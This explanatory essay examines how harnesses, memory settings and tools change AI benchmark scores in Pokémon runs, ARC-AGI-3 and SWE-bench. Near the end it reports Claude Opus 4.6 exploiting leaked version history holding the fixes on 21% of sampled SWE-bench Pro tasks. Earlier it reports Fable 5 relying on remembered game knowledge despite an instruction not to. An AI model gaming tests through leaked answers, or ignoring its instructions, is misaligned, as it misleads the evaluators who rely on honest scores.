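| Map | Current screen | Text map that fills in during exploration | Minimap that GPT builds |
| Getting around | Tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Second Gemini that plans routes | Button presses |
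| Memory | Summaries and files | Summary about every 100 actions | List of goals, notepad |
| Other helpers | Second Claude as critic | Gemini critic, Gemini solver for boulder puzzles | None listed |

The memory features save space, but they can also affect how well the model plays. According to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), once Gemini's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Keeping notes can also go wrong. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude deletes all its notes on a cave called Mt. Moon because it wrongly believes it has got through.

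By mid-April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions, and in May it finished Pokémon Blue. Zhang asked people not to conclude that Gemini was the better player, because the two models had different tools and received different information.

Zhang also kept building the harness while Gemini played. In April he added the route planner, and Gemini then solved a maze it had been stuck on. He added the boulder solver for Victory Road, a cave near the end, although Gemini could occasionally solve those puzzles without it. Zhang says his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and were never specific hints, except when he told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He seems to have given at least one other specific hint, telling Gemini to stay on a particular floor and solve its maze, but Gemini ignored it.

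None of this amounts to a walkthrough, but if a developer adds a part wherever the model gets stuck, the harness gradually handles more of the hard parts of the test. This is like choosing an interface using the same questions that later produce the score. Zhang restarted the game that May with a fixed harness and promised not to intervene. This removed the live help, but the harness still contained a solver for Blue's boulder puzzles.

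*Research Notes*, an anonymous tester's account from April 2025, describes a fairer comparison, with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 running on nearly the same harness. The tester was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. The harnesses could not be identical because o3 did not consistently read information in tool call results, so the tester moved that information to a separate message.

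### Where seeing ends and navigating begins

Gemini's minimap drew the most complaints. Zhang defends it on the grounds that people naturally build a mental map while they play, language models could not yet do this, and the minimap makes up for it.

Models needed some help with the screen. In the *Research Notes* trials, they usually began by mistaking a bed or a plant for the staircase out of the first room, and often spent 50 to 70 actions looking for the real one. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* quotes Google's report that Gemini played about as well without the screenshot, so the text had largely replaced the screenshot rather than helping Gemini read it.

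But a minimap identifies the squares in view, records squares seen earlier, and fits them all into one layout. Only the first of these tasks depends on vision. When the *Research Notes* tester gave models an accurate record of the walls, taken from the game's memory, they still could not draw a usable map, so perfect vision would not have given them what the minimap gave Gemini. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, written in December 2025, adds that good prompts made models explore nearly everything first, so they always had a good map to work from. It says that the minimap and these prompts together bypass many weaknesses in spatial reasoning as well as in vision.

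A reasonable limit on the software's help is what a person with good eyesight could see on the current screen. Software that reports only this compensates for the model's weak perception, but software that chooses where to go is navigating for it. A record of earlier screens falls between the two, since people remember where they have been, though less exactly than a computer does.

Claude's simpler harness does some of the playing. Rock Tunnel is a dark cave, and human players normally fetch an item to light it. A viewer commenting on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) noticed that Claude didn't need the item, because the overlay marked the walkable squares. Hershey's harness later labelled arrow tiles, which send a player spinning across the floor, as obstructions. That label is a judgement about what to avoid, and it made one maze easier.

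The two route-finding aids are harder to rank. Claude's tool was ordinary code that found routes for it, but only to squares on the screen. If the way forward began out of view behind a wall, Claude had to work that out. Gemini's planner could find routes across a whole explored area, but it was a second copy of Gemini, reasoning step by step without a route-finding program. Even if a tester counts both copies as the actor, Zhang was the one who decided that a separate planner would help.

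Sometimes it is unclear whether an aid would make up for a model's poor vision or its poor reasoning. In Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck there, apparently because they couldn't see the switches. If so, labelling each one "switch" would only make up for poor vision. But one viewer reported that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking square and dismissed it as decoration, in which case the label would have supplied the insight needed to solve the puzzle. A neutral label, such as "unusual floor square", on every such square would help a model that couldn't see the switch without telling it what the switch was for.

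Claude finally finished Red in May 2026, with Opus 4.7. Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. He had also removed the critic. By then, Gemini had also finished Blue without the minimap or the ready-made planner, though it could still write route-finding programs in Python.

### One harness for several models

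We cannot tell from the records of these runs which model was best. As Karten and colleagues point out, the projects used different games and harnesses, and even "steps", "actions" and "turns" had no shared definition. A model may press one button per step or queue several. Opus 4.7 could queue more than earlier Claudes, so part of its lower step count was due to a change in the rules. Time is no better a guide, because these projects paused the game while the model thought. Published times for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Blue include 813 hours and 406 hours, apparently for its first run and its rerun.

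The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition, was an attempt to fix this. Its organisers describe each system under five headings: the game information it receives, its tools, its memory, its feedback (how it checks its own decisions), and any extra training. They could then run several models in one harness, or one model in several harnesses. The task was to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, a later game, as fast as possible. The game kept running while the model thought, so slow reasoning lengthened the run.

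| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Winning team, Heatz | 40 min |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |
| Fastest entry with a language model playing in a harness | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | about 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

The last two rows share a harness, so the gap between them must come from differences in how well the models played, how fast they replied and how well the harness suited them. When the organisers tried models with no harness, they completed effectively 0% of the route. Models in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code also did poorly. They had standard tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding paths, but lost track of where they were in the story.

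Credit for the result is hardest to assign in the winning entry, by the team Heatz. A language model split the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error. The networks were fast, which matters in a timed contest, so it would be misleading to treat the winning time of 40 minutes as a language model's. The ranking also changes if entries are compared by number of steps. A team called Deepest needed 649 steps to Heatz's 1,608 but came fifth on time.

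### A harness the model writes itself

One answer to the objection that an engineer did the thinking is to let the model build the harness. Zhang moved toward this after Blue by replacing his specialist helpers with general tools that let Gemini write code and define its own helpers. Gemini then finished two more games, Yellow Legacy and Crystal.

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the rest. The model starts with screenshots, a text map, buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals, a second call to the same model checks the record of recent play for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or a stalled goal. It then rewrites the prompt, helpers, stored routines and notes, and the game continues from where it was.

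On Emerald, the strongest Gemini model, Pro, reached 98% of the milestones up to the third gym with the bare starting interface, at a median cost of $215. With self-revision it reached 100% for $130. Pro could already do nearly all of the task, so self-revision mostly saved money. The mid-sized Flash gained little, and its results varied widely. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the bare interface and did worse with every version of self-revision. Apparently, a model has to be fairly capable to write useful help for itself.

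That 98% is compatible with the earlier finding that models without a harness make no progress, because the conditions were gentler. The game advanced by a fixed amount after each decision instead of running continuously, and the "minimal" interface included the text map. The map came from the game's memory and extended slightly beyond the edge of the screen, so by the eyesight rule it gave the model a little more than a person would see.

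The routines that the model wrote during the test, from its own play, don't count as outside help, just as a map that a person drew on paper during the game wouldn't count against them. The best evidence that the routines were real achievements is that they improved. Early in a run, the model's routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%.

The first reservation is that people designed the routine of stopping to review and told the model which kinds of failure to look for. This is advice on method, like a coach's, and the difference between $215 and $130 is a fair estimate of its value to Pro. The second is that once a model has written a route-finding program, the program does the searching. A child who built an adding machine during an arithmetic test would show a lot of skill, but not at mental arithmetic. The model's programs count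 as part of the test-taker if the test is meant to show whether the model can get through the game, but not if it is meant to show whether the model can find its way by looking. Tools that a model writes for itself to solve the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles might also count as part of the test-taker.

When the model built its harness also matters. Some versions began with the harness that the model had built in an earlier run of the same game. The model was still the author, but a fair human comparison would be someone on their second playthrough with notes from the first.

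Tools that a model writes for itself can also hinder it. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu, called it in the wrong format, and repeated the same call 842 times. It was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, and the destination it was trying to select was not on the menu.

### Screenshots only, and a remembered map

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. The interface gave the model very little help by the standards of 2025, and most of the objections to the minimap do not apply to it.

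Anthropic did not publish its harness or say how many steps or attempts the run took. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by Qingze Hu, therefore used a similar harness that Hu built. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarised its history and the harness discarded the old images. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu made only one run and stopped it at 2,000 turns, so the result supports Anthropic's report only for the first of eight badges.

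Even this harness gave some guidance, because Hu's prompt suggested what the notes should cover, including location, objective and team. Hu decided in a later follow-up, *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, that the rule about notes still did design work for the model, and changed it.

Then Hu read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick a creature called Charmander, and that its own next step was to collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop in Viridian City and take it back. The model did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Hu was using a Chinese translation of the game, yet the notes were full of the official English names. The prompt included an instruction, in capitals, not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon.

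Fable 5 named an item before the screen had shown it, so it was certainly drawing on memory. It is harder to say how much this helped. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu gave the same model and harness 2,000 turns at a fan-made game, released in January 2026, which the model was unlikely to have read about. The model got as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed, and described itself as blocked 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed. It walked past a healing centre and five hours later could not connect the building with a quest that pointed to it.

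Hu acknowledges that the new game also had harder mazes, so memory can't explain the whole difference. It is also unclear whether memory explains the result on Crystal, an official game with plenty of guides, where Fable 5 never got past an early road in 763 turns and three tries. Hu thinks the model remembers Crystal only in outline, which is possible, but the road may just have been hard to read on the screen. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports that the model played Sapphire, which it remembered well, faster than FireRed, though Hu had changed the prompt by then.

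Taking away the maps and tools removes outside help but not what the model learned in training, and telling it not to use that knowledge evidently doesn't work. Whether this spoils the test depends on who the model is compared with. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) timed recent models to the first badge in Blue. The fastest, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time, while the human record is about 11 minutes. People who set such records know the route by heart, so a model's memory gives it no unfair advantage over them, though it would give it a large one over a child playing for the first time.

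Hu proposes testing how well a model can explore by sight by keeping FireRed's familiar look but rearranging its geography. The test would work like the one in which a facilitator and a typist saw different pictures. The map on the screen would differ from the one the model remembers, and the model's route would show which one it was following.

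## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two interfaces, 62.7% and 99.9%

Rearranging a familiar game, as Hu proposed, would stop a model from relying on what it remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, instead hired eleven developers to make 135 new puzzle games. The games make up ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test with one harness and 99.9% with another.

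### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help as they did in StarCraft. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", much as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues left out the skull and crossbones.

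The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the AI's number of actions on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The credit for a completed level is

(*h* / *a*)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, a player who completes only the first three levels, at the human pace, gets (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or about 29%. The total score is the average over all games. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

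An AI could therefore total 30% by playing a few games efficiently or many games wastefully, so the total doesn't show what share of the games it finished. Squaring also penalizes forgetting heavily. If a model doubles its actions on a level because it has to rediscover a rule it forgot, it loses three-quarters of the credit.

The baseline comes from nearly 500 members of the public, who played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize released data for 25 of the games with *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and in that data people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried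 the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI estimated from these records that the average tester would score 48%.

Those 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation shows them to models only through the providers' own services. The last 55 are private and reserved for a competition. Scores on different sets aren't comparable, partly because anyone can study the public games before building a system to play them. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, much as Block's machine gives stored replies, but on a smaller scale.

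It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private set is harder. The foundation called the public games easier in its paper, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls them harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same harness, which fits the paper's claim better.

### The March 2026 rule

At launch, the foundation allowed no tools and no harness in its official ranking, apart from the basic software needed to send the grids and record the moves. Every model received the same short prompt, which said that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win, that it should reply with an action, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

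The foundation wanted to measure the model, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these games. An engineer who has played some of the games can write advice into the prompt or choose tools that suit them, as Zhang did for Pokémon when he added a boulder solver. The foundation compared the model to a person who walks into its testing centre for the first time, with no training, strategy briefing or external tools. Its president, Greg Kamradt, described the policy as "No training wheels" in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He argued that smarter models need less of a harness, and that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn whatever a person can, would need none.

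The foundation also had experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. In Arcgentica, a harness from the AI company Symbolica, a coordinating agent did not interact with the game but gave jobs to other agents, which sent back short summaries. Both harnesses could solve the three games that their builders had seen.

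The foundation concluded from the Duke results that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough, so poor perception did not explain its zero on tr87. That seems right. The foundation also concluded that success on games the engineers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, but the results support this less well. The engineers had not seen tr87 either, so the harness did carry over to one of the two games. The other, bp35, was among the hardest for people, so failure on it is weak evidence about the harness.

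The foundation acknowledged that the rule also had a gap. Testers reach a commercial model through its provider's API, the connection that lets outside programs send it requests. A model might use its own tools behind the API, where the tester can't see them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this side of the API "a blackbox". Kamradt defended the rule by saying that the foundation had to draw a line somewhere. He said that whatever a company sells to all its customers has to be fairly general, while a prompt written by a tester may contain a person's ideas about how to play.

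This line puts the same software inside or outside the actor depending on who runs it, and the line moves over time. The foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. Researchers first added this to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. By the March rule, the technique was help for GPT-3 but part of the model for o1.

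The comparison with an untrained visitor has limits too, because a model may have trained on similar material. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC test, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The new games reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the foundation had released three of them for a preview competition in July 2025. Kamradt said the foundation asks providers whether they have trained on its tests and relies on their answers.

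### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot between moves

The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Opus 4.6. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the record had reached 1.5% by June 2026, and the foundation had reworded the shared prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, so even the plainest interface now included a little advice on method.

The foundation had analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation blamed the low scores on faulty reasoning. OpenAI then examined runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. At first OpenAI also saw a model that thought at length about each move but made no progress. But Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, so OpenAI also examined the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3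 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened on each turn.

1. Sol received the grid and reasoned privately about what to do.
2. It sent a visible reply containing an action and perhaps a short note.
3. The harness kept the reply but discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, Sol could see what it had done but not the plans and insights behind it.
4. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

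The fourth step affects even fairly short games. At one character per square, a grid takes 4,096 characters, so the record can hold at most 42 grids. Level 6 of a game called vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model playing at that pace would no longer have the level's opening moves in its record by the time it finished.

OpenAI turned on retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available to it, and compaction, which summarises a long record instead of deleting the oldest part. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. It reasoned for less time before each move because it no longer had to work out the game again.

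This is strong evidence that the harness had lowered Sol's score, because the model and the games were the same in both conditions. A model that keeps losing its plans will also look like a poor reasoner in the records, so the harness may have caused some of the errors that the foundation had found in other models. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and it did not publish a separate score for each change, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

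The 38.3% that OpenAI reported for Sol also doesn't show that Sol was better than its main rival, Claude Opus 5, which had just set an official record of 30.16%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two scores, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games and Sol on the public ones.

François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation and devised the ARC tests, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general API settings that are "available to all API users". He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. His position follows from the line Kamradt drew, since retained reasoning happens behind the API. The Decoder adds that the dispute partly concerned an older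 kind of connection, which may have lacked features that Claude's API already offered. If so, the two companies' models were not tested on equal terms, even though the interface was identical.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions, which it called the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness is a plain interface, the same for every company, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long sessions, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

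| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

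The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 percentage points when both use max effort and 80 when both use low effort, so the Provider Adapter's benefit depends on the setting. Astra did almost equally well with the adapter however much it reasoned, but needed a lot of reasoning without it, perhaps because it had to reconstruct the game on every turn.

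The Provider Adapter, the better condition, was also cheaper at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting under both conditions, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.

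One row looks wrong because, under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low reasoning. ARC Prize does not average scores over several runs, so some of the difference could be luck, but 17.7 points is equivalent to almost ten complete games out of 55. ARC Prize offers no explanation. One possibility is that with private reasoning switched off, Astra did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. At low effort, it may have done a little thinking in private, which the harness discarded, and written less in the reply. ARC Prize publishes replays of its runs, so someone could check whether Astra's visible replies were longer with no reasoning.

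The same row may also help to separate the effects of the two settings. If Astra did no private reasoning at "none", there was no reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that rise would then have to come from compaction, or from some other difference in how the session's history reached the model. This is also conjecture, because testers cannot see the reasoning state that OpenAI preserves.

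### The comparison that misled people

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9% as having maxed out the benchmark. Many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made Astra look almost thirteen times as good. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which The Next Web had itself published earlier. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

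That is still a large improvement, and it weakens the claim in the article's headline. Changing the model while keeping the same harness added 55 points. The two settings also helped Sol far less, bringing it to only 38.3% on the public games. A difference between the game sets seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between that score and 99.9%. The Provider Adapter therefore lets a capable model use what it has learned, but it doesn't play the games itself.

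The foundation's claim that Astra outdid people also depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result with labels, because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The foundation called the result a milestone but did not claim that Astra was an AGI.

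### Does a player's memory count as help?

Under its testing policy, the foundation aims to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for people and AI, and in some respects it does. According to ARC Prize, both received the same prompt and a list of the available actions, and neither learned that this was an ARC test. People also got only one attempt at each game.

Neither harness gives the model what the human testers had. People saw a coloured picture, while the models in these runs received the grid as text. People had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move and what they planned to do next. The Standard harness gives the model written notes and an exact copy of recent grids, which people did not have, but removes its earlier thoughts. The human equivalent would be a player who forgets the whole game after every move and has to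 start again from a transcript and some notes. The foundation did not test people that way, and they would presumably have needed many more actions.

The foundation has reasonable arguments for the Standard harness. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, and Astra was very good at it. Its notes condensed whole scenes into a kind of algebra it had invented, which recorded the lengths of mechanisms, the coordinates of controls and the order of the next moves. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A shared interface also stops companies from competing through hidden systems built around their models. If each company supplies its own memory system, a tester can't easily tell whether one model learned faster or just kept better records because of that system.

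On the other hand, retained reasoning contains only what the model produced, with no added facts about the game or advice from an engineer. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. This kind of memory seems to pass the test that caught the facilitators, because there is no second party whose knowledge could appear in the answers.

Compaction is more doubtful, because choosing what goes into the summary can be a large part of understanding a game. If Astra writes its own summary, compaction is much like taking notes, but if OpenAI uses another model or detailed instructions, some of the credit for the score belongs to that model or those instructions. OpenAI says only that "we summarize it and continue", without specifying how the summary is written.

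When a model is compared with people, its retained reasoning should probably count as part of the test-taker, because the human testers kept theirs. A low score without it is weak evidence that a model can't learn unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have led readers to badly underestimate the model. To measure how much each setting matters, a researcher could run one model four ways on the same games: with retained reasoning alone, with compaction alone, with both and with neither. Using an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, would also let the researcher see what writes the compaction summary.

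### Results since October 2026

Several models have since scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores up to 20 November, gives 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition, gives Standard scores for three of these models.

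| Model | Score in the official list | Standard harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 points |

Faisal says the higher GPT and Gemini scores came from the Provider Adapter. Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably did too, since its Standard score is lower.

The choice of harness changes the winner. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the first column and Fable 5.2 in the second. Fable 5.2 and Argon are nearly tied in the first column but 31 points apart in the second. Fable 5.2 may write better notes or depend less on its earlier private reasoning, but the scores alone can't show which.

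Scores this close to 100% leave little room to rank the leading models, so the Standard harness is now more informative for that purpose. But its rankings partly reflect how well a model works without its earlier reasoning, which matters little to a customer whose product keeps that reasoning. The test is still hard for some models. In the same list, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October.

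### Harnesses that let the model write code

Other harnesses add much more than memory. One, called PRO-LONG, logs every observation, action and outcome, and the model searches the log with code. The design is similar to that of the Duke harness. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that such searches stay manageable even when a log exceeds 100,000 lines.

The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could write and execute its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program that found routes. It then added one for combat and one that predicted the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no similar tools.

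Code is especially useful under this scoring system because only actions in the game count. Suppose a person spends 20 moves learning the rules of a maze and 40 getting out, including some wrong turns. A model that learns the rules in the same 20 moves can then write a simulation, try thousands of routes in it without adding to its move count, and walk the shortest one in 25. The model finishes in 45 moves and the person in 60, although the model learned no faster. People can also plan without making moves, but only as far ahead as they can keep track of in their heads.

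Two companies reported near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 5 using their own harnesses. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, describes giving the model files, a search command and the ability to run scripts. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and completed every level. NVIDIA announced that its agent system, AVO, had raised Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%.

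Both companies compared their result with Opus 5's official score, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives as 30.16%. That score came from the 55 semi-private games. Strands used 25 games, the size of the public set. AVO completed 183 public levels, according to news.baeke.info (2026), and the 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to the foundation's human data. The runs behind the apparent 70-point gain therefore differed in both harness and games.

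The harnesses almost certainly helped, though. Five days after Opus 5's official result, OpenAI pointed out a public game on which no leading model in the official ranking had got past the first level. Opus 5 completed that game with both harnesses. To measure the gain, a tester would need Opus 5's score on all 25 public games with the Standard harness.

A model can also clear the public games without relying on programs that simulate them. *VISTA* (2026) presents a harness built around pictures of the game, on the grounds that code may struggle to describe visually more complex worlds. With Opus 5, this harness completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions. AVO, which sent the model text and no images, needed 6,624, or 12% fewer. NVIDIA cautions that the two systems differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show that text is better, but Opus 5 does appear able to play from either text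 or images.

Some formats do part of the player's task. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can show a game as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of what changed after the last move. The player has to interpret an image or a grid, but a summary of objects already groups the squares that belong together, and a list of changes already gives the result of comparing two grids. When the task is to discover what a key does, that comparison is part of the task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) accordingly treats a changed description, or the removal of the images, as a different test environment even when the game is the same.

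The foundation's annual competition gives better evidence about whether a harness works on games its designers haven't seen. Entrants may build any harness, but the final ranking uses the private games, and the programs run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a separate entry, whose agents record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in their own files. They scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking.

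These systems were purpose-built, and some of their developers also trained the models for the contest, so their scores don't show what a model can do unaided. But the scores do weaken the foundation's argument from March that engineered harnesses fail on unseen games. The results also suggest that the best harness isn't always the most elaborate. In June, when an earlier Tufa entry won an interim prize, ARC Prize reported that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised its own code. The third-placed entry had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off.

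## Coding benchmarks: separating the model's share of a score from the harness's

ARC Prize can run its games with very little harness because a player only has to name the next move. A programming test needs more. In SWE-bench, a family of tests built from real software projects, the model gets a copy of a project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code. The scorer then runs checks that failed before the change and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers judged clear and solvable. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, is harder. Its reference solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

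A language model can't open those files or run those checks by itself. A tester who pasted the relevant files into the prompt instead of using a harness would give the model more help, because finding those files is often a large part of fixing a bug.

### A command line and a loop

mini-SWE-agent keeps the harness as small as its developers could make it. It gives the model one tool, the bash command line, where typed commands can search files, edit them and run programs. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes another, until it submits its changes or reaches a limit. SWE-bench uses this harness for its "bash-only" ranking, which is meant to compare language models directly. Its main ranking mixes systems of every kind, including some that make several attempts and review them.

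*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. At each step, mini-SWE-agent sends the model about 800 tokens of fixed instructions and tool descriptions, while OpenCode sends 7,000 and Claude Code sends 16,600.

Even a harness this small affects the result. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, so a long session overflows the context window and ends. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, lost 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks this way. With Claude Code and OpenCode, which use compaction to shorten the conversation, it lost at most one attempt each. The overflows probably had little effect on the score, because the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses.

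A small harness can also expose answers that a larger one hides. Morph, a company that sells search software for coding agents, says that SWE-bench Pro's test environments contained each project's full version history, including the later change that fixed the bug. SWE-agent, an older and more elaborate harness, hid the history folder when it listed files, but mini-SWE-agent did not. A user who ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks reported that it exploited the history on 21% of them. The maintainers closed the report in March 2026.

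SWE-agent dates from 2024, when John Yang and colleagues argued that models, like people, need interfaces designed for them. They gave models special commands for moving around a project and editing it, and showed that such design choices could substantially change the same model's score. Newer models seem to need the special commands less. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study in which capable models did as well with bash alone, at lower cost. In their own tests on 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score when they removed either Claude Code's editing tools or its command line.

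### The same model in two harnesses

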